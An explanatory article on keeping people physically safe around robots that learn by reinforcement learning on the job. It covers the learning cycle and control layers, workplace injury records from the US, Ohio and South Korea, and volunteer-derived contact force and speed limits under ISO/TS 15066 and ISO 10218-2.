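# Keeping people physically safe around robots that learn on the job

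## How a robot learns on the job, and how that can hurt someone

In robotics, online learning means updating a robot's behaviour from its own experience while it operates in the real world. An ordinary factory robot repeats motions that an engineer wrote and tested beforehand. A robot that learns online starts with rough behaviour, tries variations on it, receives a score for each attempt and shifts towards whatever scored well. Roboticists call this trial and error reinforcement learning. It changes the robot's policy, the learned function that turns what the robot senses into its next action.

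Researchers do much of this training in simulation, where a collision costs nothing. But contact is hard to simulate well, and robots at work meet situations that no fixed set of training data covers, so part of the learning has moved onto physical machines. *Learning while Deploying* (2026) describes 16 two-armed robots that went on learning across eight tasks, grocery restocking among them. A few months later 

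*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reported up to 96 robots pooling experience to improve one shared policy. People stay close to such robots. In this fleet, operators marked each attempt at a task as a success or a failure and reset the scene for the next one.

A robot arm on a workbench might learn on the job to hand metal brackets to a worker. In a similar experiment, Kupcsik, Hsu and Lee (2016), *Learning Dynamic Robot-to-Human Object Handover from Human Feedback*, had an arm learn to pass a 1.5-litre water bottle to a person who came towards it. The software tuned seven settings, including how stiffly the arm held its course and how the fingers responded to the load, and drew new values for them from a probability distribution on every trial. The person took the bottle, then scored the handover from 1 to 10 or compared it with an earlier one. That person was therefore the first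 to encounter each untested set of values.

### One turn of the learning cycle

Current systems replace the seven settings with a neural network that reads camera images. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes one that learned jobs such as fitting a memory card into a motherboard. Its learning cycle also applies to the bracket arm.

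At each step, cameras on the arm's wrist and beside the bench supply small images, 128 pixels on a side, and the arm's own sensors supply its position and the forces on it. The policy uses this information to compute a bell-shaped spread of possible motions, and the software draws one of them, usually near the middle, for the arm to execute. A second network, trained on about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, then checks whether the task is complete and returns a reward of 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. This network is right a little over 95% of the time. The software stores the whole step in memory, and a separate process running in parallel updates the policy using batches of stored steps, half from human demonstrations and corrections and half from the robot's recent experience.

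The update rests on another learned function, Q(s, a), which estimates the total reward that will follow from taking action a in situation s. For each stored step the learner nudges Q(s, a) towards

r + γ Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ the situation that came next, a′ the policy's action there, and γ a number a little below 1 that makes late rewards count for less. The learner then changes the policy so that actions with a high Q become more likely, and sends the new version to the arm.

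This arithmetic favours speed. With γ at 0.98, a successful handover 20 steps away is worth about 0.67, and one 10 steps away about 0.82. The finished policies of Luo and colleagues took 5.4 seconds per task on average, against 9.6 seconds for policies that only imitated people. Such speed is purely a benefit when the robot is working on a motherboard, but the benefit is less clear beside a worker, because a success-or-failure reward doesn't reflect how hard the gripper brushed a wrist on the way unless a designer adds that to the reward.

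The policy update also includes a bonus for randomness, which keeps the arm trying alternatives. Deliberately trying actions whose results the learner does not yet know is called exploration.

### A slow layer above a fast one

Motors need instructions far more often than an image-reading policy supplies them. Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024) describe a typical arrangement in *SERL*, an earlier software package for robot learning. The policy sets a target position 10 times a second, and a lower-level motor controller adjusts the motors 1,000 times a second to move the robot toward it. Each target therefore governs 100 controller steps.

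The controller behaves as if a spring and damper joined the gripper to the target, so it pulls harder when the target is further away. This is called impedance control. Suppose the policy places a target 10 centimetres behind the worker's palm, and the gripper meets the palm at step 30. Without a separate limit, the controller keeps pressing towards that target for the remaining 70 steps, until a new one arrives at step 100, and the new target may be no better. In free air, an arm moving at half a metre per second covers 5 centimetres in the 100 steps between targets.

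Some newer policies can commit the arm to a motion for longer. The policy in *Learning from Fleet Experience* outputs a chunk of consecutive actions at once. If a robot carries out the whole chunk before using its cameras again, a mistake continues until the chunk ends.

The fast layer is also a good place to put a safety limit, because a limit there acts on every one of the 100 steps. Luo and colleagues want a controller safe enough for the policy to explore with random actions, but their stated concern is damage to the robot and the objects it handles. A setting gentle enough for the pins of a circuit board may also be gentle enough for a hand, but that has to be measured separately.

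### What learning adds to the ordinary danger of a machine

Any powered arm can hit someone, but a learning arm also takes some bad actions as part of how it learns. *A human-centered safe robot reinforcement learning framework with interactive behaviors* (Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues, 2023) notes that a model-free learner, one that has no model for predicting the effects of its actions, cannot avoid a destructive action until it has tried that action or a similar one. Left to itself, the bracket arm stops letting go too early only after it has dropped some brackets. Because the learner can generalise from similar actions, one dropped bracket can make many related mistakes less likely. Starting from 20 to 30 human demonstrations, as Luo, Xu and colleagues do, also gives the learner examples of sensible behaviour. Both effects should reduce the number of bad trials, but not to zero.

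A robot that learns on the job is hard to test because a safety test covers only the policy the robot was running at the time, and that policy keeps changing. In the 96-robot fleet, individual robots could even run different versions at once. *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics* (2014) called for protection both during and after learning, and found a considerable gap in safety assurance for robots that learn new tasks on the fly. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) explains that under the 2025 revision of the industrial robot standard ISO 10218-2, engineers can no longer treat a robot as collaborative in itself and can validate only the application. On a natural reading, a new policy changes the application.

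Most updates presumably improve the robot's performance. Learning with 96 robots raised success at packaging phones from 79.2% to 98.3%. But the 98.3% figure comes from 120 trials and measures only whether the robots completed the task. A dangerous motion that never appears in 120 trials could still occur in as many as one trial in 40, at the 95% confidence level.

Errors also arise in situations that the training never covered, such as when the night shift has different lighting, or a new worker wears gloves and reaches with the left hand. The network outputs a motion even when its training data contained nothing similar. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) divides the field into safe exploration, while the robot learns, and safe execution, once it is in use. An arm that learns on the job needs both at once because it is still learning while in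 use.

### Who stands near the arm

Researchers usually sort the people around a robot by role. Jean Scholtz's 2002 scheme, which *Evolution of flexible industrial assembly* (2022) summarises, lists supervisor, operator, teammate, mechanic and bystander. For physical injury, how close people are to the robot and how much they know about it matter more than their job title, and four positions cover most cases.

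An operator demonstrates the task, corrects the robot or takes over control, often from a distance with a hand controller. That distance protects the operator well, but in many set-ups the operator also resets the task by hand between attempts, reaching into the space where the arm has just been moving.

A teacher who guides the robot's arm by hand cannot keep any distance from it. The lesson requires contact, so a rule that stops the arm at any touch would also stop the teaching.

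The co-worker, here the person receiving brackets, shares the table with the arm and puts a hand next to the gripper on every cycle. This person knows roughly what the arm does but is busy working and will not watch it continuously.

The bystander may know nothing about the robot. *How to Communicate Robot Motion Intent* (2023) defines bystanders as people who share neither the task nor its goal with the robot but still occupy part of its workspace. Scholtz's bystander understands the robot's behaviour well enough to work around it, but a cleaner who leans on the bench may not. In that case, only safeguards that don't depend on what the cleaner knows or does will help.

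### How the harm happens

The simplest way a robot can injure someone is by hitting them. The severity of the injury depends on the robot's speed, the shape of the part that hits the person, and the effective mass, which is the mass a person feels when a given point on the robot hits them while moving in a given direction. For one common lightweight arm, the effective mass is typically 3 to 6 kilograms.

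How badly a collision hurts someone depends a great deal on whether the body part can move away. In unconstrained contact it can, as when the gripper knocks a raised hand and the hand swings back. In constrained contact, or clamping, the robot traps the body part against something else. *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) gives the standard case, in which an arm descends towards a table with the operator's hand underneath.

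Time is a separate matter. A contact begins with a transient phase, the brief force peak of the impact, and may continue into a quasi-static phase of sustained pressing. The conventional boundary is half a second. Combining the two distinctions gives four situations at the bracket bench:

| | Transient phase | Quasi-static phase |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained contact | The gripper knocks a raised hand, which swings away | The arm keeps pushing the hand back |
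| Constrained contact | The gripper strikes a hand lying on the bench, then retreats | The gripper holds the hand against the bench |

ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 technical specification on collaborative robots, blurs them. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) found that it defines quasi-static contact in one place by trapping alone and in another by trapping plus long duration, so it is unclear how to classify the lower left case. The specification allows at least twice as much force in a transient contact, so engineers who read it differently can arrive at different permitted speeds for the same arm.

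Edges and points make collisions more dangerous. If a tool slips off a screw or the arm misplaces a part, a sharp corner can hit a person's hand. Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects*, dropped weighted metal edges onto trapped pig claws and chicken drumsticks. A sheet 1.5 millimetres thick with a mass of 2.6 kilograms injured pig bone at speeds above 1 metre per second. In a companion study, *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets*, Kirschner, Yang and colleagues (2024) swung similar edges at pig feet that were free to recoil. Of 720 impacts at up to about 2 metres per second, 333 cut the skin and 19 reached tendon or bone. The masses and speeds that caused injury were more than double those in the trapped tests. Pig feet are an imperfect substitute for human hands, which could be injured more easily because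 heat treatment at slaughter toughens the pig skin.

A robot can also injure someone without touching them, by letting go of a heavy part too soon during a handover. A common rule is to open the gripper once the person pulls with a set force. *How do Humans take an Object from a Robot* (2025) used a threshold of 3 newtons, roughly the weight of a 300-gram object, and also opened the gripper after 10 seconds without a sufficient pull. Under such rules, a robot can release the part when someone only bumps it. In *Active Contact Sensing for Robust Robot-to-Human Object Handover* (2026), Li, Shao and Hsu had the robot move the object slightly up and down to check for a firm grip, which resists in both directions, while an accidental touch resists in only one. In tests with 12 people and 30 rigid objects, 97.5% of handovers succeeded. At that rate, a worker who takes 200 brackets a day would see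 about five handovers fail, though not every failure is necessarily a drop. If the bracket arm is still learning when to let go, it tries out different release times while handing parts to the worker.

### Layers of protection

Engineers use several safeguards at once against these dangers. Limits on force and speed, together with compliant control, soften any contact. A safety filter, which is a separate program, checks each proposed action and changes or blocks it if it could be unsafe. Cautious learning methods reduce how often the policy proposes such actions. Human operators step in when they see trouble, and an emergency stop brings the arm to a safe state, usually a full halt in which it can remain without harming anyone. Different safeguards can cover different dangers. For example, *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) pairs a filter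 that caps the force of an impact with a force sensor on the gripper that limits sustained pressing. *SafeExplorer* (2026) reduced falls in a simulated four-legged robot during training, but it still lists hardware safety mechanisms, human supervision, emergency stops and formal validation as necessary for complete safety.

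## What injury records show about people working near robots

None of the main injury datasets separates robots that learn from robots that repeat a fixed program. Most of the machines in them were conventional factory robots, so the data can't be used to estimate the risk from an arm that learns on the job. They show who gets hurt near robots, how badly, and often what the person was doing at the time. Much of this should also apply to learning robots, because it depends on when and why people come within reach of a machine.

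### Deaths, severe injuries and compensation claims

The longest series of American records covers deaths. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, which government statisticians compile from death certificates, medical examiners' reports, news stories and other documents. Because the census had no code for robots, Layne searched the written descriptions for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless", then read the matches to confirm that a robot was involved. Layne found 41 deaths in 26 years. Stationary robots were involved in 34 of them, and in 32 of the 41 the robot made contact with the person while moving under its own power.

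The number of deaths hardly changed, from 19 in the first 13 years to 22 in the next 13. Yearly installations of industrial robots worldwide grew from about 50,000 to 400,000 between 1993 and 2017, so deaths per robot probably fell.

Counts like this depend heavily on the method. *Robot Safety, Everything But Routine* (Anandan, 2015) cites a search of incident reports from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator. The search found 37 robot accidents and 27 deaths between 1984 and 2013. Layne's figures include 32 deaths for 1992 to 2012 alone, so the OSHA search missed at least five deaths unless the two searches defined robots differently. Layne expects the total of 41 to be low too, partly because the keywords left out terms such as "manipulator".

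For nonfatal injuries, *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) identified 77 robot accidents in OSHA's severe injury reports from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots accounted for 54 accidents and 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots accounted for 23 accidents and 27 injuries, mainly fractures of the legs and feet.

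The reporting rules partly explain this pattern. Employers themselves report the amputations, lost eyes and hospital admissions in the data, and their reports come from only 32 of 54 states and territories, according to *Severe Work-Related Injuries in the Oil and Gas Extraction Industry*, an analysis of the same system for another industry. The data therefore include an amputated fingertip but not a broken finger splinted at a clinic the same day. Michigan is excluded because it runs its own safety programme, although it and Ohio had the most deaths in Layne's count, with six each.

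The largest dataset comes from Ohio, because a state-run insurer there covers about two-thirds of workers. For *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) searched the insurer's claims by keyword and found 2,399 matches. Three reviewers read each match and judged 1,076 to be related to robots. About 85% of these were medical-only claims, meaning the worker missed seven days or fewer and received no wage replacement. The most common diagnoses were open wounds and bruises.

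The median claim cost $532, but the mean was $7,718 because a few injuries were very severe. Six claims for permanent total disability made up about half of the $8.3 million total. A typical robot injury in Ohio was therefore minor, but a safety programme aimed only at typical injuries would miss the injuries that account for most of the cost.

Many of these claims have little to do with a robot hitting anyone. Overexertion, which includes back strains from loading parts into a robot station, accounts for 20.6%, and slips, trips and falls account for another 10.6%. In 301 claims an object or piece of equipment struck the worker, and in 144 it caught or compressed part of the body. Those 445 claims, 41% of the total, are the most likely to involve the collisions and clamping described earlier, though in some of them the object was presumably a part or a tool rather than a robot.

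Claims fell by 51% over the period, and claims with eight or more days off work fell by 61%. Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards may have contributed, which is plausible. But these are counts rather than rates, because the researchers lacked reliable employee numbers. A count also falls when factories employ fewer people, or when a large employer leaves the state scheme to insure itself. Manufacturing claims fell from 68 in 2001 to 23 in 2020, but pandemic shutdowns may have lowered the 2020 count. However, robots became more common over these two decades, and if that was true of employers in the scheme, claims per robot fell by more than 51%.

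Self-insurance also limits which injuries appear in the Ohio data. The data include only one claim for death benefits, while Layne counted six deaths in Ohio. The two periods overlap only in part, but self-insurance may also help explain the difference, because very large employers tend to insure themselves, including the kind of car plant where industrial robots are most common.

### What "collaborative" means in the Ohio data

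Suresh and colleagues classed 75.7% of the Ohio claims as "collaborative", but the data don't support the conclusion that three-quarters of robot injuries come from collaborative robots, the arms that manufacturers design to limit their force around people.

Two reviewers read each claim's description, which was one to three sentences long, and judged whether the robot was collaborative, whether it was caged and whether it was powered. A third reviewer helped settle disagreements. They counted a case as collaborative if it involved an application such as assembly, material handling, quality inspection or welding, so the category describes the work that the person and the robot were doing. A heavy welding robot with no force limit could qualify, and welders, cutters and solderers were the largest single occupation among the claimants. Force-limited arms were scarce for much of the period,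 and Suresh and colleagues date the safety standards for collaborative applications to 2012 and 2016.

| What the reviewers coded | Share of the 1,076 claims |
|---|---|
| Collaboration | Collaborative 75.7%, autonomous or automatic 3.2%, undetermined 21.1% |
| Cage | Caged 13.9%, uncaged 31.2%, undetermined 54.8% |
| Power | Powered 48.5%, unpowered 18.8%, undetermined 32.7% |

Reviewers used the label "collaborative" loosely. They applied it to 815 claims but identified only 336 robots as uncaged. In at least 479 of the collaborative claims, or 59%, either the robot was in a cage or the description had too little detail to tell. Someone who climbs into a cage to free a jammed part is close to a robot, but this is a different situation from passing brackets back and forth with one across a bench.

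The power figures help show what better software could prevent. In 202 claims the robot had no power, so no control program, learned or otherwise, was moving it. Workers can still hit their heads on a stationary robot arm or hurt their backs lifting part of one.

The 75.7% figure suggests that most people hurt around robots were sharing a task with them, not passing by. It doesn't show whether force-limited arms are safer than conventional ones. That comparison would require knowing which type of arm was involved in each claim and how many hours people spent beside each type.

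### What people were doing when they got hurt

Robot accidents tend to happen when normal operation is interrupted. At least 24 of the 41 deaths in Layne's study happened during maintenance. The descriptions give the type of maintenance for 17 of those deaths, and in 12 of the 17 the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. The true share of deaths during maintenance could be higher, because older descriptions were short. Descriptions mention maintenance for 42% of the deaths up to 2004 and 73% of the later ones.

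Injuries in South Korea follow a similar pattern. Lee, Shin and Lim (2021), in *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, examined 369 accidents from 2009 to 2019. Of these, 43% happened during maintenance and 11% during installation or preparation. The other 46% happened while the robot was operating, but typically during what Lee and colleagues call abnormal jobs, such as removing debris without properly stopping the robot, or checking whether the products were in good order. In 52% of all accidents, the robot caught or crushed part of the person's body, and in 36% it collided with them.

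An older OSHA manual, drawing on studies from Sweden and Japan, lists programming and program refinement among the activities during which many robot accidents happen. In conventional programming, a technician teaches the robot a task by steering it through the motions with a handheld control, and the robot then repeats them. According to a related OSHA directive, the technician sometimes has to stand within the robot's reach while the power is on.

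Individual cases show the same thing. OSHA's *Robotics* page summarises one of the first American deaths on record, in which a worker entered a robot's working range to do maintenance. The robot pinned the worker against a steel safety pole, a clear case of constrained contact. EHS Daily Advisor, a trade publication, describes three later cases: a Volkswagen worker installing a robot, Regina Elsea dealing with a malfunction, and Wanda Holbrook carrying out periodic maintenance.

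A 2015 death at a water-bottling company in Washington State shows how an automatic safeguard can contribute to an accident. Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, in *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, describe a driverless forklift that stopped when its sensors detected something in its path and restarted by itself once the path was clear. The forklift had stopped and sounded its alarm, and investigators believe that a 45-year-old warehouse coordinator went to pull a piece of plastic off its forks without pressing the emergency stop. The coordinator was probably under the raised forks, where the sensors couldn't detect a person. Once the plastic was gone, the forklift resumed work and the forks came down.

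The forklift was stationary but still unsafe, because it could move again without anyone's permission. A learning robot that pauses between attempts can pose the same danger. If the robot uses a camera to detect when the scene is ready for the next attempt, an operator who puts the last bracket back in place may also start the robot.

#### How much of this applies to learning

The percentages above are shares of accidents, so they don't directly measure how dangerous an hour of each activity is. That also depends on how many hours workers spend on each activity, which none of these studies measured. If maintenance takes up 5% of the time that Korean workers spend near robots, its 43% share of the accidents makes an hour of maintenance about 14 times as dangerous as an hour of other work. If it takes up 43% of the time, it is no more dangerous than other work. The 5% figure seems closer to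 the truth for a caged production robot, which is meant to run for long stretches with nobody inside the cage.

Online learning makes these interruptions routine. If the bracket arm tries a handover once a minute, the operator who resets the parts reaches into its space 480 times in an eight-hour shift, whereas an operator might enter a production robot's space only when something jams. Corrections and demonstrations add to the exposure, especially when a teacher moves the arm by hand.

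The usual remedy is also harder to apply to learning robots. For conventional robots, Layne recommends guarded cells, with a complete power shutdown and lockout whenever someone enters for non-routine work. In a lockout, the worker physically secures the power switch so that nobody can turn the machine back on. An engineer can do this before repairing a learning arm, but the arm needs power while someone corrects its movements. The robot doesn't need to move during a scene reset, but a full lockout 480 times a shift would be so slow that people would probably start to skip it. A designer can instead require a monitored stop that only the operator can release.

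Conventional programming has some protections that online learning lacks. The robot moves slowly during a programming session, and the session ends before production begins. An arm that learns on the job may practise at working speed, and its training has no clear end. Its co-workers can also lose some of the benefit of their experience. In Ohio, 98 of the claims came from agency workers placed in manufacturing. Suresh and colleagues note that temporary workers often know little about the workplace and have had too little safety training. A policy update could put an experienced co-worker in a milder version of the same position, because the arm may no longer move as the co-worker expects.

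There are good reasons not to assume that accidents with learning robots would be as severe as these. The robots in Layne's count included die-casting and injection-moulding machines, welders, presses and driverless forklifts. A lightweight arm with an effective mass of a few kilograms is far less likely to crush someone to death, though it can still cut a hand with a sharp part. Designers also know that people will reach into a learning robot's workspace, whereas many of the workers who died had entered a space that the designers expected to be empty.

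Operating a robot by remote control doesn't fully protect the operator. Schoonover and colleagues describe a worker who was moving the power cable of a remote-controlled demolition robot. The control unit on the worker's waist bumped the machine, which then moved and pinned the worker against a wall. An operator who wears or carries a controller while resetting a scene could have the same kind of accident.

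### What the records leave out

The largest gap in the records is how many hours people spend near robots. Anandan compares robot deaths with all 4,585 American workplace deaths in 2013 and correctly concludes that they are rare, but few jobs put people within reach of a robot. The available figures count machines instead of hours. CDC's *Robotics in the Workplace* puts American sales of professional service robots at 158,000 in 2022, up 48% in a year. Sales figures don't show whether a robot works in an empty warehouse aisle or right beside people.

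Another gap, noted by Schoonover and colleagues, is the lack of standard codes for robot injuries, which is why all of this research depends on keyword searches. In 2023, Layne reported that the Bureau of Labor Statistics was considering separate codes for robots. These would make the cases easier to find, but a single code for "robot" wouldn't distinguish a force-limited arm from a welding robot.

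Some injured people never appear in the data. Ohio's workers' compensation system leaves out the self-employed and many contingent workers, and others don't file claims because they fear retaliation or don't understand the system. These gaps may matter more for learning robots than for factory robots, since much of the work with learning robots takes place in research laboratories, where a student who is not an employee would normally have no claim to file.

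The data are also old for this field. Layne's data end in 2017, the Korean data in 2019, the Ohio data in 2020, and Sanders and colleagues' data in 2022, so none of them cover the humanoid robots and large fleets of learning robots of 2025 and 2026.

The American datasets leave out near misses because they include only cases that involved a death, a severe injury or a claim. A lawsuit against the humanoid robot company Figure AI gives an idea of what this can leave out. Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, filed the suit in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He claims that the company fired him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives.

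Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025) gives more detail on the allegations. Gruendel alleges that one robot malfunctioned and punched a stainless-steel refrigerator, leaving a gash about 6 millimetres deep and narrowly missing an employee. Another robot allegedly came within two feet of kicking a person in the head. The complaint also alleges that impact tests on the Figure 02 robot produced forces more than 20 times the human pain threshold. Employees allegedly stood near the robots without required barriers or reliable emergency stops, and the company allegedly had no incident-reporting system when Gruendel arrived.

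A Figure spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations were falsehoods it would discredit in court. As of early December 2026 there appears to be no public ruling or settlement, so these remain one side's claims in an employment dispute. Neither alleged near miss injured anyone, and Kalil's account doesn't connect them to learning during operation. But if they happened as Gruendel describes, none of the datasets above would have included them, even if those datasets had covered 2025.

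None of these datasets has a field for whether the robot was learning. Suresh and colleagues suggest adding the robot's model number to injury reports, which would help identify force-limited arms. But the model number doesn't identify a learning robot's policy. An investigator would also need to know which version of the policy was running, whether updates were switched on, and whether the harmful motion came from the policy, an operator's command or a safety filter.

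Learning robots could make much of this easier to collect. Systems like that of Luo, Xu and colleagues already record every step for training. With a camera that covers the whole workspace, a company could use such logs to work out how many hours people spent within reach of the arm and how often it touched them. If the company kept the logs after training moved on, it could then calculate injuries and near misses per hour for each version of the policy.

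## How much contact force a person can safely take

Most of the force limits engineers use for robots that touch people come from experiments in which a machine pressed or struck volunteers until the contact started to hurt.

### How volunteers' pain became a standard

German accident insurers drew up some of the first limits. According to *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, a summary by the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), the insurers' research institute first searched the literature for injury data, and a first recommendation came out in 2009. The insurers then worked with the University of Mainz to measure pain directly. Melia and colleagues at Mainz tested 100 volunteers at 29 places on the body, using a hand-operated press to push an aluminium block, 14 millimetres square with rounded edges, slowly against the skin until the pressure became slightly painful.

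ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 specification, took its pressure limits for clamping from the Mainz study. Its limits for blunt contacts and impacts came from older literature and were only preliminary, as Behrens, Pliske, Umbreit and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*. They set out to replace the preliminary values with measurements from 112 volunteers at 28 places on the body.

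The researchers tested clamping with a press like the one in Mainz. For impacts, a pendulum struck the same spot repeatedly, usually 0.05 metres per second faster each time, until the volunteer said "stop". The volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones so that they wouldn't tense their muscles before a blow. None of them was injured. Doctors ruled out any test on the neck muscle because vital nerves run close to it, so the limit there is an estimate.

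These limits allow more pain than their name suggests. The limit for each body site is the third quartile of the measured pain thresholds, so about three in four tests would already have hurt slightly at that force. Behrens and Pliske (2019) give the full figures in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, the project's report to the insurers. When a blunt probe clamped the back of the dominant hand, pain began anywhere between 32 and 287 newtons. The third quartile was 148 newtons, which they rounded to a limit of 150.

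People tolerate more force in a brief blow than in sustained clamping, but how much more depends on the body part. The proposed limits for the palm of the dominant hand are 190 newtons for clamping and 480 for a blow, while those for the abdomen are 60 and 80. ISO/TS 15066 allows at least twice as much force in a blow as in clamping, which looks about right for the hand but too generous for the abdomen.

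A narrow object hurts at a lower force than a broad one, so the limits come in pairs, one for force and one for pressure, and a contact must stay within both. For the back of the dominant hand, Behrens and Pliske recommend a force of at most 150 newtons and a pressure of at most 170 newtons per square centimetre. If a gripper presses evenly on 0.6 square centimetres of the hand, it reaches the pressure limit first, at 102 newtons.

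The two German teams disagree about pressure. For a clamped palm, the Mainz limit is 260 newtons per square centimetre and the Fraunhofer team's is 70. Behrens and Pliske used the same kind of press as the Mainz team and measured similar forces, but they say they don't believe the Mainz pressures are people's real pain thresholds. Their comparison group had only about ten people, but a South Korean team that tested 90 men got results much closer to theirs than to the Mainz team's. The Mainz values also imply, oddly, that the jaw muscle tolerates 110 newtons per square centimetre when clamped but only 50 when struck. Anyone who relies on the 2016 pressure limits for a clamped hand should probably treat them as too high.

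Behrens and colleagues also found statistically significant differences between men and women for 45 combinations of body site and contact type, and built a formula that adjusts the limits to the share of men in a workforce. Their published limits assume a workforce that is 70% men. A workplace with mostly women would need different limits at those sites, presumably lower ones. Finding no difference at a site is weak evidence that none exists, because a reliable comparison needs at least 41 people of each sex and many of the tests had fewer.

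### From force to speed

ISO 10218-2:2025 has since incorporated the contact limits, which DGUV says was done to bring verified values into the standard. The standard expresses limits as force, pressure or energy. Energy is the most convenient for a robot's software because it can be calculated before the arm touches anyone.

Suppose the gripper pins a hand against the bench. The moving arm has kinetic energy

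T = ½mv²

where m is its effective mass in kilograms and v its speed in metres per second. If the hand behaves like a spring of stiffness K, the arm stops once the spring has absorbed all of that energy, so T = ½Kx², where x is how far the hand compresses. The force at that moment is Kx. Eliminating x gives the peak force:

F = √(2KT)

*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* takes this formula from the final draft of ISO 10218-2. The limit for blunt contact with a hand is 0.49 joules. With the specification's hand stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre, that gives a peak force of 271 newtons, slightly below the 280 newtons that ISO/TS 15066 allowed in a transient contact.

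Rearranging the energy formula gives the highest permitted speed, v = √(2T/m). The table lists this speed for the bracket arm, using an effective mass of 4 kilograms. The limits for sharp objects come from tests on pig tissue, in which researchers looked for skin damage. In those tests, a wedge is a straight right-angled ridge, a sheet is about 1.5 millimetres thick, and an "edge" is a pointed corner where three faces meet.

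| Contact | Energy limit | Speed at 4 kg | Basis of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt surface on the chest | 1.6 J | 0.89 m/s | Pain |
| Blunt surface on the hand | 0.49 J | 0.49 m/s | Pain |
| Blunt surface on the face | 0.11 J | 0.23 m/s | Pain |
| Sheet on a clamped hand | 0.11 J | 0.23 m/s | Skin damage |
| Wedge on a clamped hand | 0.05 J | 0.16 m/s | Skin damage |
| Edge on a clamped hand | 0.02 J | 0.10 m/s | Skin damage |

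The same arm can therefore move almost five times as fast near a hand when it carries something blunt as when it could trap the hand under a sharp corner.

This simple form leaves out the body's recoil. When a hand is free to move away, part of the energy moves the hand instead of compressing it. ISO/TS 15066 accounts for this by replacing m with a combined mass μ, where 1/μ = 1/m + 1/m_h and m_h is the mass of the body part. If m is 4 kilograms and a free hand is 0.6 kilograms, μ is 0.52 kilograms and the permitted speed rises to about 1.4 metres per second. If the whole arm recoils as a single mass of 5.6 kilograms, the permitted speed is 0.65 metres per second. The simple form is therefore appropriate for a clamped hand and cautious for a free one.

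The speed in the formula is the relative speed of the person and the robot. If a worker reaches towards the gripper as fast as the gripper approaches, that speed doubles and the energy of the collision quadruples.

A robot can't rely on reacting after contact, because the force peaks too soon. In *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, a pendulum struck 37 men on the upper arm and thigh, and the force peaked on average 29 to 41 milliseconds after contact. A policy that sends a new target every 100 milliseconds would usually send the next one after the peak. Stopping quickly still helps limit the sustained pressing that follows.

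### Why half the robot's mass is a poor substitute

The calculation above assumed an effective mass of 4 kilograms. ISO/TS 15066 estimates effective mass as the load plus half the mass of the robot's moving parts. This is easy to calculate, but it gives the same value for every posture and direction.

The real effective mass depends on how easily the joints give way. An arm with a bent elbow folds when something pushes against it, so it feels light. An arm stretched almost straight can hardly fold when pushed along its length, so it feels heavy. In symbols, the effective mass m in a direction u is

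1/m = uᵀ J M⁻¹ Jᵀ u

where M describes the arm's inertia in its current posture and J converts the speeds of the joints into the speed of the contact point.

The half-mass rule and the full formula can give very different effective masses. In their 2022 tests, Kirschner and colleagues calculated 5.5 kilograms for a Franka arm with the half-mass rule and 2.9 with the full formula. For their 2024 drop tests, they found a posture in which a robot holding a screwdriver had an effective mass of only 1.5 kilograms.

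*A General Safety Framework* recommends that engineers switch to the full formula, but in 2022 measurements a Franka arm exceeded the intended force limit by much more with that formula than with the half-mass rule. The researchers drove four commercial arms into a device that imitates a clamped hand, at speeds that should have kept the force within 280 newtons. With the half-mass rule, the Franka could move at 0.40 metres per second, and the force reached 289 newtons at the central test position. With the more accurate mass from the full formula, it could move at 0.55 metres per second, and the force reached 413 newtons.

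The more accurate mass estimate therefore gave the more dangerous speed, probably because both calculations leave out how quickly the robot detects a contact and how far it travels before it stops. For the Franka arm, the half-mass rule overestimated the mass, which happened to offset these missing factors. The rule didn't offset them for every robot. A Techman arm moving at 0.28 metres per second reached 427 newtons, although the researchers had expected the formula to predict too much force because they had only the arm's total mass, including parts that don't move. For contact with a person's back, the formula mostly predicted too much force, which would slow the robot unnecessarily.

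Kirschner and colleagues conclude that engineers should measure the forces in brief clamping contacts rather than rely on this model. That seems right for setting a final limit, but the full formula is still useful for comparing postures to find those in which a collision would carry less energy.

### Sharp tools and the 0.25 metres per second rule

The final draft of ISO 10218-2 also offers a simpler option, a reduced-speed mode in which a robot with blunt surfaces counts as safe in any contact below 0.25 metres per second. By the energy formula, a robot moving at that speed reaches the blunt limit for the hand at an effective mass of about 16 kilograms. It reaches the limit for the face at 3.5 kilograms, so even the 4-kilogram bracket arm is slightly over. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* objects to the rule because a heavy robot can exceed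 the force limits while moving slowly.

Sharp tools are a bigger problem. An edge that traps a hand at 0.25 metres per second carries more than 0.02 joules if its effective mass is above 0.64 kilograms, and almost any robot arm is heavier than that. The rule excludes sharp shapes, but a robot that hands out metal brackets can't avoid them.

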